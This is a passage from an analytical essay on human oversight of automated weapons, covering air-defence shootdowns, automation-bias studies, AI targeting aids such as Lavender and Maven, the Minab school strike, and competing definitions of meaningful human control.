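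The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share their information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating method was largely automatic, and the board proposed giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Only the third shortfall concerns the division of work between crew and computer. More control would probably have saved White, because someone would have had to approve firing. It would have done little for the Tornado if the Patriot crew had the same screen and the same missing codes.

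### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key himself, so a human was in the loop. The computer's data were largely correct.

Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared testimony from the crew of USS *Vincennes* with the ship's data tapes. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment around the control room.

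An operator aimed an identification friend or foe (IFF) query at the airport just as the airliner took off. The aim did not follow the target automatically, and he left it on the airport for almost 90 seconds. He received one military reply, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. The airliner answered only in the mode that civilian aircraft use.

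The crew also got the altitude wrong. Their radio warnings to the aircraft gave its height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which matched the tapes. Then, in the last minute, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking the screen in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft still climbing. When the first missile left the ship, the Airbus was ten miles away at about 12,950 feet. A supervisor later remembered it at 7,800 feet and six miles away, but according to the tapes it was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

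Navy doctors suggested that the petty officer, convinced he was watching an attack, had unconsciously fitted the data to it, which they called "scenario fulfillment". One officer stood up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, the captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer's information.

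This does not clear the designers completely. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude as it changed, and the IFF setting made the first mistake easy. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays, though he doubted the altitude reports had settled the decision. Rogers had known of the aircraft for only three minutes and 40 seconds, it was heading towards him, and it did not answer his warnings. General George Crist of Central Command, however, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had at first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor.

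The crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, made a similar mistake on 22 December 2024, when they misidentified two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, fired at both and shot one down. Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", and that the battle watch captain, who had the authority to intervene, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

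The *Vincennes* case is good evidence that operator involvement is not a safeguard in itself. The ship's crew overlooked correct numbers, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong symbol. Checking an independent source could have exposed either error, but only the *Vincennes* crew had one, and they could have checked it at a glance.

### The tasks that automation leaves over

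Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervisors so often fail. Writing mainly about factories and power stations, she argued that designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, but then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at both monitoring a machine and taking over from it. Vigilance experiments since the 1940s have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Taking over is harder still. Manual skill fades without practice, and the operator has to understand quickly what the machine has been doing, just when something unusual has gone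 wrong. So the person taking over needs to be more skilled than an ordinary operator, though the job offers less practice.

Bainbridge also argued that if engineers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check each of its decisions in real time. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. She warned that early automated plants depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would lack this experience. Her final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

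Patriot fits this argument closely. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who worked on the answer, found that after 1991 the Army had given its most automated air defence system less experienced crews and less training. The training was largely rote drills, which left crews no better than the software at handling unfamiliar situations. In his view, an inadequately trained crew makes the system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official classification. He had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his view doesn't rest only on hindsight. His account is still personal, and draws on cases and earlier research rather than a controlled comparison of crews.

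The Army's changes after 2003 partly tested his advice. Instructors began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other posts before becoming proficient. Hawley reports that in later trials of new software, crews kept making errors like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

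He does not conclude that Patriot should lose its automatic mode. A mass of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on checking everything, and he also considers it an error to trust the system too little. He wants crews to learn from difficult cases when to trust the system and when to look harder. Even so, he doubts that anyone can supervise a complex automatic weapon reliably, which is a serious objection to any policy that relies on the supervisor as its main safeguard.

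### One supervisor for many machines

Engineers use a ratio called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can supervise:

**machines per operator = (time a machine can run unattended + time it needs from the operator) ÷ time it needs from the operator**

If each machine can run alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator could in theory supervise six machines, but would be busy every second. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that performance is likely to fall once operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time, which in this example allows only four machines. They had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, in groups of 8, 12 or 16. With 16 missiles, the participants performed markedly worse and lost track of the situation. The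 calculation also assumes that the machines need attention in turn, but an enemy can make them all need it at once.

More recent work looks more encouraging at first. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker studied a swarm commander in a field exercise run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but he or she still completed the missions. One way to manage so many robots is to give orders to groups instead of steering each robot, much as switching Phalanx to automatic replaces many decisions with one.

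However, completing missions is a weak test of how well someone supervises weapons. The Patriot units of 2003 completed their missions and engaged every missile that threatened the areas they defended.

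## Approving targets that a machine proposes

A decision support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, leaving people to decide whether to attack, so a human is in the loop for every strike. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to notice that one symbol was wrong. A targeting officer may have more time but also hundreds of proposals to review, and much of the evidence for each comes from the software that proposed it.

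### From sensor data to approval

IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank paper, gives a hypothetical example. Analysts ask the software to find and rank targets in an area. The software combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of vehicles hidden at one site, and social media posts in which people nearby mention unusual military movement. The analysts get a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilian buildings for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The software proposes several, and someone with the authority approves one.

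| Stage | What the software does | What the approver can check | What the approver usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathers images, intercepts and reports | The date of an image, if the screen shows it | What the sensors missed |
| Identification | Labels an object or a person | Whether the image looks like the label | How often the software mislabels similar things |
| Matching with records | Attaches an existing database entry | Whether the entry fits a recent image | Notes in databases that the software does not read |
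| Ranking | Puts the candidates in order | Whether the top entries seem reasonable | What the software ranked too low to notice |
| Strike options | Proposes weapons and estimates civilian harm | Whether the weapon suits the target | Who is in the building now |

If the software gives a target a confidence level of 90 per cent, nine out of ten such targets should be real, but only if somebody has tested the software on similar material and the enemy has not changed its habits since. The approver therefore cannot rely on the confidence level alone, and needs a source that the software did not use to check the proposal properly. IAPS points out that the software has already framed the decision by the time a human formally authorises the force.

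### The arithmetic of a weak check

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 10 per cent of them are wrong. A reviewer looks at every target and catches a fifth of the errors.

**wrong targets approved = proposals × share that are wrong × share of errors the reviewer misses**

If a machine proposes 1,000 targets, 10% of them are wrong, and reviewers approve 80% of the wrong ones, then 80 wrong targets receive human approval. The number of refusals is a poor measure of how good the review is, because a reviewer who rejected every fifth proposal without reading it would also stop about 20 of the 100 errors.

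| Reviewer | Correct targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Refuses one in five at random | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| Catches a fifth of the errors and refuses nothing else | 900 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Catches four-fifths of the errors and refuses nothing else | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |

Careful review is slow. One person would need 83 hours to review about 1,000 proposals at five minutes each, but less than six hours at 20 seconds each.

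### How often people follow a wrong machine

The example depends on the share of errors a reviewer catches, and psychologists have tried to measure what lowers that share. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine does not report. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

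In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would change their judgement of a target when a robot disagreed with them. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. When it disagreed with the 423 people in the second, they reversed their answer 67 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

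The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. But they were trying to remember something they had seen only briefly, rated their own confidence at only about 55 per cent, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they had some reason to listen to a partner whose accuracy they didn't know. The experiments can't show that participants trusted the robot because it was a machine, since no group got the same random advice from a human. The researchers also say that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

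Who takes part in a study also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts tasks from their own field found weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

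*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) has the largest sample for a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then got a suggestion, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The instructions attributed the suggestion to a human analyst or an AI, and described that adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

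Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they switched to follow the AI varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background, rose to 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices distrust AI, that a little knowledge makes people trust it too much, and that more knowledge corrects this. However, these rates count all changed answers, not just mistaken ones, and following the AI was often right. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants had correctly identified barely more than half of the aircraft, and many therefore needed help.

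*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample, using the same test. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The cadets also, sensibly, switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians.

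Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure may be too high. Kahn and her co-authors write that they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. However, 702 people had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in 45 per cent of them, which gives about 1,580 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 1,592. It therefore seems to include rounds in which participants were right at first, the AI agreed and they had nothing to change.

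*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the study closest to real targeting. According to its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions in two experiments using a replica of a real targeting aid. They showed algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), apparently summarizing the same study, adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information closed the gap. It also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

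The experiments suggest that trained people doing familiar work don't simply obey a machine. This counts against the critics, who often treat automation bias as inevitable. But the studies leave out much of what an approver faces. In the aircraft and drone tests, participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, while an approver sees the machine's proposal first. A short experiment also can't easily reproduce the two-hundredth proposal of a shift, or a commander who wants more strikes. And Kahn and colleagues say their design could detect only cases where people followed wrong advice, not cases where they missed a problem because the machine gave no warning.

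More reliable software can make reviewers less likely to catch its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In the example above, if the software's error rate fell to 5 per cent and the reviewer stopped catching anything, 50 wrong targets would get through instead of 80. That would still be a worthwhile improvement, but it would come entirely from the software.

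### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine* of Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that, early in the war, officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the account, the military had checked a sample of several hundred targets and knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

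If these figures are right, the list held about 3,700 people who should not have been on it, and one officer could have reviewed the whole list in 206 hours. Confirming the target's sex would catch a woman listed by mistake, but would not catch a man listed by mistake.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, also think the report of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. That would shift responsibility to commanders, but it would not make the approver's job easier, because accepting lower confidence produces a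 longer list of targets with more errors.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter because, as Qalyoen (2026) notes in *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making*, neither Lavender's design nor its training data are public. The officers' account is specific enough to take seriously, but the 10 per cent figure is their report of an unpublished check, and it depends on whom the military counted as a militant.

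### Maven in the war against Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons. In Maven, Anthropic's Claude model ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. This may save lawyers time, but it also means the software supplies both the target and the argument for attacking it.

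Maven has greatly reduced the number of people involved in targeting. Kahn and colleagues recount that, before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff can be more efficient, but some of those two thousand people might have noticed errors.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and a total of 13,000 after a month. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Each target may have had a longer review, because planners can examine fixed sites long before a war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that humans kept the final decision on what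 to attack and when. There are no published figures on how long the approvers spent on each target or how many proposals they refused, so nobody outside the military can tell how effective the approvals were as a check.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* puts the number of children killed at 123. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

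The school building had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016 a wall separated it from the compound, and the school had its own entrance, a playground and a website. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its entry.

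According to former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the compound probably came from a target list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. But with an old record and no older photograph to compare with the new one, they would have had little reason to doubt the target. It is also unclear whether anyone ordered target vetting, an optional procedure that checks the intelligence behind a target.

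The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Officials familiar with it told Bloomberg, according to Hindustan Times, that the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. They also said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistaken strike.

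None of this shows that AI chose the school by its own analysis or mistook it for a barracks. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site. Even if that is right, Maven could have been passing on an entry that people had made years earlier, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system made an independent decision. EconoTimes also quotes General David Petraeus, who believes that a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but human approval is not a safeguard if the person approves an out-of-date entry.

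If the officials are right about Maven, the personnel at Central Command took the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was sound, a kind of error that the West Point experiment could not test. On that account, the approver was locked out by not knowing a crucial fact, as was the crew that shot down the Tornado, but in this case another part of the same government had the fact on file.

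More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing's official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), described its subject more broadly as the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI. A week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, according to Briseño (2026) in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

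### Using the software to check targets

The same case supports an argument for more AI. Albergotti writes that a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the strike, and software can do both for every target on a list far faster than people can. Some targeting experts want software to automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a human. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

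In the example of 1,000 proposals, an automatic check that caught half of the 100 errors would leave 50, and the reviewer, who catches a fifth of what remains, would bring that down to 40. If the reviewer relied on the check and stopped looking, 50 wrong targets would go through, which is still fewer than the 80 that would get past the reviewer without the check. But if the reviewer stopped looking in the mistaken belief that there was a check, all 100 would go through. Something like this may have happened at Minab, if personnel assumed that Maven was checking for old data when nobody had given it that task.

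An automatic check therefore has to use information that wasn't used to produce the target. A program that read only the official database would have confirmed the Minab entry every time, but one that could read the 2019 note or the school's website might have stopped the strike. Someone also has to test how many known errors the check misses and tell the approvers, so that they don't assume a target is valid because the check raised no warning. False alarms can also lead people to ignore a check, as happened with the F-16's warning systems.

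On-screen explanations are a less certain remedy. In the Israeli experiments, more detail made people more willing to accept the machine's information, which helps only when the information is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best designs make users verify a result independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An approver at Minab would have learned more from two dated photographs shown side by side than from a paragraph on why the site ranked highly.

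Commanders also have to want proposed targets checked. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries now use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If they judge a targeting cell by how many strikes it prepares, a tool that removes targets will seem to slow it down. When a warning appears, the approver needs the time and authority to hold the strike until someone has investigated.

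## Rival definitions of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the standard that human control over attacks must be real and not nominal. Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament group Article 36, coined the phrase in 2013. Article 36 (2016) derives the standard from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantial sense.

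Governments accept the general idea of meaningful human control. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, notes that no country in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva had publicly endorsed weapons entirely outside human control. But governments disagree about what a person must know and do for control to count, and above all about when the person must exercise it. In 2025 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the talks, asked governments whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon starts, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

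### Article 36

Heather Roff, who later developed the concept with Moyes, recalls his original conditions in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*:

- The people responsible have adequate information about the context of the attack.
- A human operator starts the attack by a positive action.
- The people who plan and carry out the attack are accountable for it.
- These conditions apply to each individual attack.

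The 2016 paper adds that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users, and that there should be "a potential for timely intervention".

The condition about individual attacks matters most, because international humanitarian law requires people to make legal judgements about attacks, and the size of an attack therefore determines how often somebody has to judge. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects. But if commanders could call a whole campaign one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover many strikes that would be unlawful on their own. Under this condition, a commander could send drones against one column of tanks but not let them go on to attack whatever column they found next.

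Article 36 is less strict about overrides than its reputation suggests. It writes that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for a system that operates over a longer period, because information goes out of date when people enter the area or the commander's intention changes. In equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time both mean less control, though a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land. For a weapon that finishes its attack in seconds, a sound judgement just before launch may be enough. The paper gives no maximum time or area. Article 36 also reads the law as requiring a capacity to cancel or suspend an attack, but does not explain how this applies to a missile that nobody can recall.

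### Horowitz and Scharre

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, both of whom have worked at the Pentagon, proposed a more permissive standard in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). It has three conditions:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

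Horowitz and Scharre started from the weapons that armies already use, and wrote that militaries had worked on keeping control of them "since the invention of the bow and arrow". They accept control exercised before launch, through design, testing, training and the decision to fire, and do not require anyone to be able to stop the weapon afterwards.

Their standard is still demanding. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a veto, but their rote training would probably have failed the condition about operators. Its weakness is that it sets no limit on how much one decision can cover. An informed officer could consciously launch a weapon that searches for targets for nine hours and still meet all three conditions, if the information at launch was good enough.

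### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory of meaningful human control. They built one on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Wood (2026) quotes the two conditions that resulted, which in plain words are:

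- Tracking: the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Plain facts, such as that an object is a tank, can be among these reasons.
- Tracing: somebody can trace what the system does back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a stop button or human intervention at a particular moment. A munition that recognised an ambulance beside its target and turned away would be tracking a relevant reason, even if nobody was watching. The tracing condition would not be met if an operator had a working stop button but did not know that the computer could be wrong.

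Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they can neither follow the reasoning that the law requires nor adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood objects that people control many things that do not respond to reasons, such as an office thermostat. If a colleague who would fall ill in a cold room is coming for a meeting and Wood forgets to raise the temperature, the thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's needs. Wood thinks that he still controls it and has merely neglected a duty. In the same way, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle, though they use it criminally.

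Wood is right that a tool need not understand anything. He supposes that he can change the thermostat only early in the morning, and says this makes no difference. But if the colleague arrives unannounced at noon and starts to shiver, Wood can't adjust the temperature, though he may be to blame for the setting. Unlike Wood's account, the tracking condition identifies this loss of control.

However, the two philosophers may have been too quick to reject every autonomous weapon. If "the system" includes the crew as well as the machine, an operator with a usable veto can respond to changes that the weapon cannot. Tracking then requires an override only when the machine cannot react to the facts that may change.

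### A scale of control

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) argue that the human has to catch failures before they harm civilians, be answerable for violations, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. How much control this takes depends on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works, so they reject any single standard for all weapons.

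They measure control on a scale of five levels, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Their earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, sets it out as follows:

| Level | What the program does | What the human does | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in selecting targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | In |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | In |
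| 3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack | In |
| 4 | Selects and engages targets | Supervises, and can abort the attack | On |
| 5 | Selects and engages targets | Nothing after planning and activation | Out |

Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest what the exceptions might be:

- Level 3 could be enough for an attack on a target that people chose at the planning stage, if an operator confirms that nothing important has changed.
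- Level 3 could also be enough for attacks on people in a desert or on the high seas, where no civilians are present. The person who approves the attack can still check whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering.
- Level 4 could be enough for defences that shoot only at objects, such as incoming shells.
- Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the limits of time and space were so tight that each choice of target was reliably a human's.

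Weapons that loiter, learn or move in swarms are harder to predict, so they would generally need a higher level.

The model requires an override only at level 4. At the first three levels, a person decides before the attack, and no one needs the ability to call it off afterwards. Most fire-and-forget missiles meet level 1 because they lock on to a target the operator has already picked.

The British Brimstone missile is a harder case, because in one mode it searches a box the operator has drawn on the map. The operator must believe there are targets in the box, but the missile picks the targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this borderline and would not make an exception for it. They point out that the Royal Air Force found this mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan and had the missile modified so a person could mark the target with a laser.

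Targeting software used in recent wars exposes a defect in the scale. An officer who picks targets from a machine-generated list is at level 2, which Amoroso and Tamburrini count as high control, even if the officer spends 20 seconds on each name. They try to prevent such hasty review by also requiring training against automation bias and displays that explain the machine's suggestions, and these requirements may matter more than the level.

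The rule would also be politically difficult, because every exception would need international agreement. A ship's gun such as Phalanx would break the rule in automatic mode until governments agreed to allow it.

### The Red Cross's limits

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for international humanitarian law, asked states for new binding rules. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wanted to prohibit using autonomous weapons against people. For the others, it proposed a combination of limits:

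- Targets: for example, only objects that are military by their nature.
- Duration, area and scale: small enough for a person to exercise judgement and control over a specific attack.
- Situation: for example, only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- Supervision: a person can supervise effectively, intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

This is the clearest demand for an override in any of the five definitions, though the word "combination" leaves some doubt about how much each limit must do. In 2019 the Red Cross had already told the Geneva talks that control "in the wider loop", meaning control through planning, did not capture what the law requires.

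Amoroso and Tamburrini think the Red Cross proposal differs from their own model mainly in its default. Their model would forbid low levels of control except where states have agreed to allow them. The Red Cross proposal would permit any autonomous weapon that falls outside its two prohibitions and stays within its limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that a government could exploit this default, but it would let existing missile defences stay in use without a separate agreement on each.

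### Control before the attack

The Dutch government once argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control entirely at the planning stage. Wood gives the most detailed defence of this idea, arguing that control depends on the weapon's rules. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set those rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out.

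Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent officer who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it at night when the farmers are at home. The officer can also set it to deactivate at a certain time, require several sensors to agree before it attacks, and load a list of markings that identify objects it must not strike. Each measure rules out some mistakes without anyone having to watch the weapon. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because their users could no longer foresee what they would do.

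Wood then argues that a person who sets these limits has thought about the whole attack, while one who accepts a machine's recommendations may have stopped thinking. He calls the anti-tank weapon "will-extending" and warns that decision support systems are often "will-offloading". The experiments on automation bias only partly support him, since trained soldiers often rejected the machine's advice. But an approver working from a bad database, as at Minab, may well have less control than an officer who sets the limits carefully.

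Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that planning is adequate only for targets that commanders know about in advance. If a weapon looks for targets of opportunity, the state still owes civilians a duty of care but can no longer influence what happens to them. The newer version of the Israeli Harpy, for example, can circle for up to nine hours, during which the enemy may move a radar next to a school.

A simple calculation shows why time matters so much. Suppose that a commander has checked that no civilians are in an area, and that civilian vehicles enter it at random, on average once every two hours:

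**chance that a civilian vehicle has entered = 1 − e^(−time since the check ÷ average time between vehicles)**

Here e is about 2.718. The chance is 1.7 per cent for a weapon that strikes two minutes after the check, 22 per cent after half an hour and 99 per cent after nine hours. If the weapon searched an area with twice as much traffic, the chance after two minutes would roughly double, to 3.3 per cent. A decision made in advance is therefore a good substitute for an override as long as the facts behind it are likely to hold.

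Design is also limited by what people know in advance. The engineers of Auto GCAS could build in the pilot's choice because they already knew what it would be, but the people who set Patriot's criteria could not know how many friendly aircraft would be overhead. A later override is still not automatically better than an early limit, because the supervisor may be inattentive or misinformed. For example, a weapon that deactivates itself after ten minutes will do so even if its supervisor is asleep.

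### Four cases

Four cases bring out the differences:

- An automatic weapon has a locked stop control, and the code is in an envelope beside the operator, as it was in Gagarin's cabin.
- An air defence battery such as Patriot fires automatically at missiles and aircraft, and its crew has a veto.
- A pilot selects one enemy aircraft and launches a fire-and-forget missile that nobody can recall.
- A loitering munition is hunting for radars over a wide area when its link to the operator breaks, and it continues the hunt.

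The table applies each definition to them. The judgements are inferences, since the definitions' authors did not consider all of these cases.

| Definition | Locked stop control with a code | Automatic battery with a veto | Fire-and-forget missile | Loitering munition with a broken link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes if the attack is brief, or if the operator can enter the code in time | Passes only if the crew has the information to spot an error | Passes: one known target and a short flight | Fails: a long search that nobody can stop |
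| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if the operator knew of the lock and allowed for it | Passes if training and information are good | Passes | May pass if the operator planned for a lost link |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if the weapon or the operator can react to new facts in time | Fails if the crew has learned only to trust the symbol | Probably passes, though the missile ignores most new facts | Fails unless the munition can recognise what has changed |
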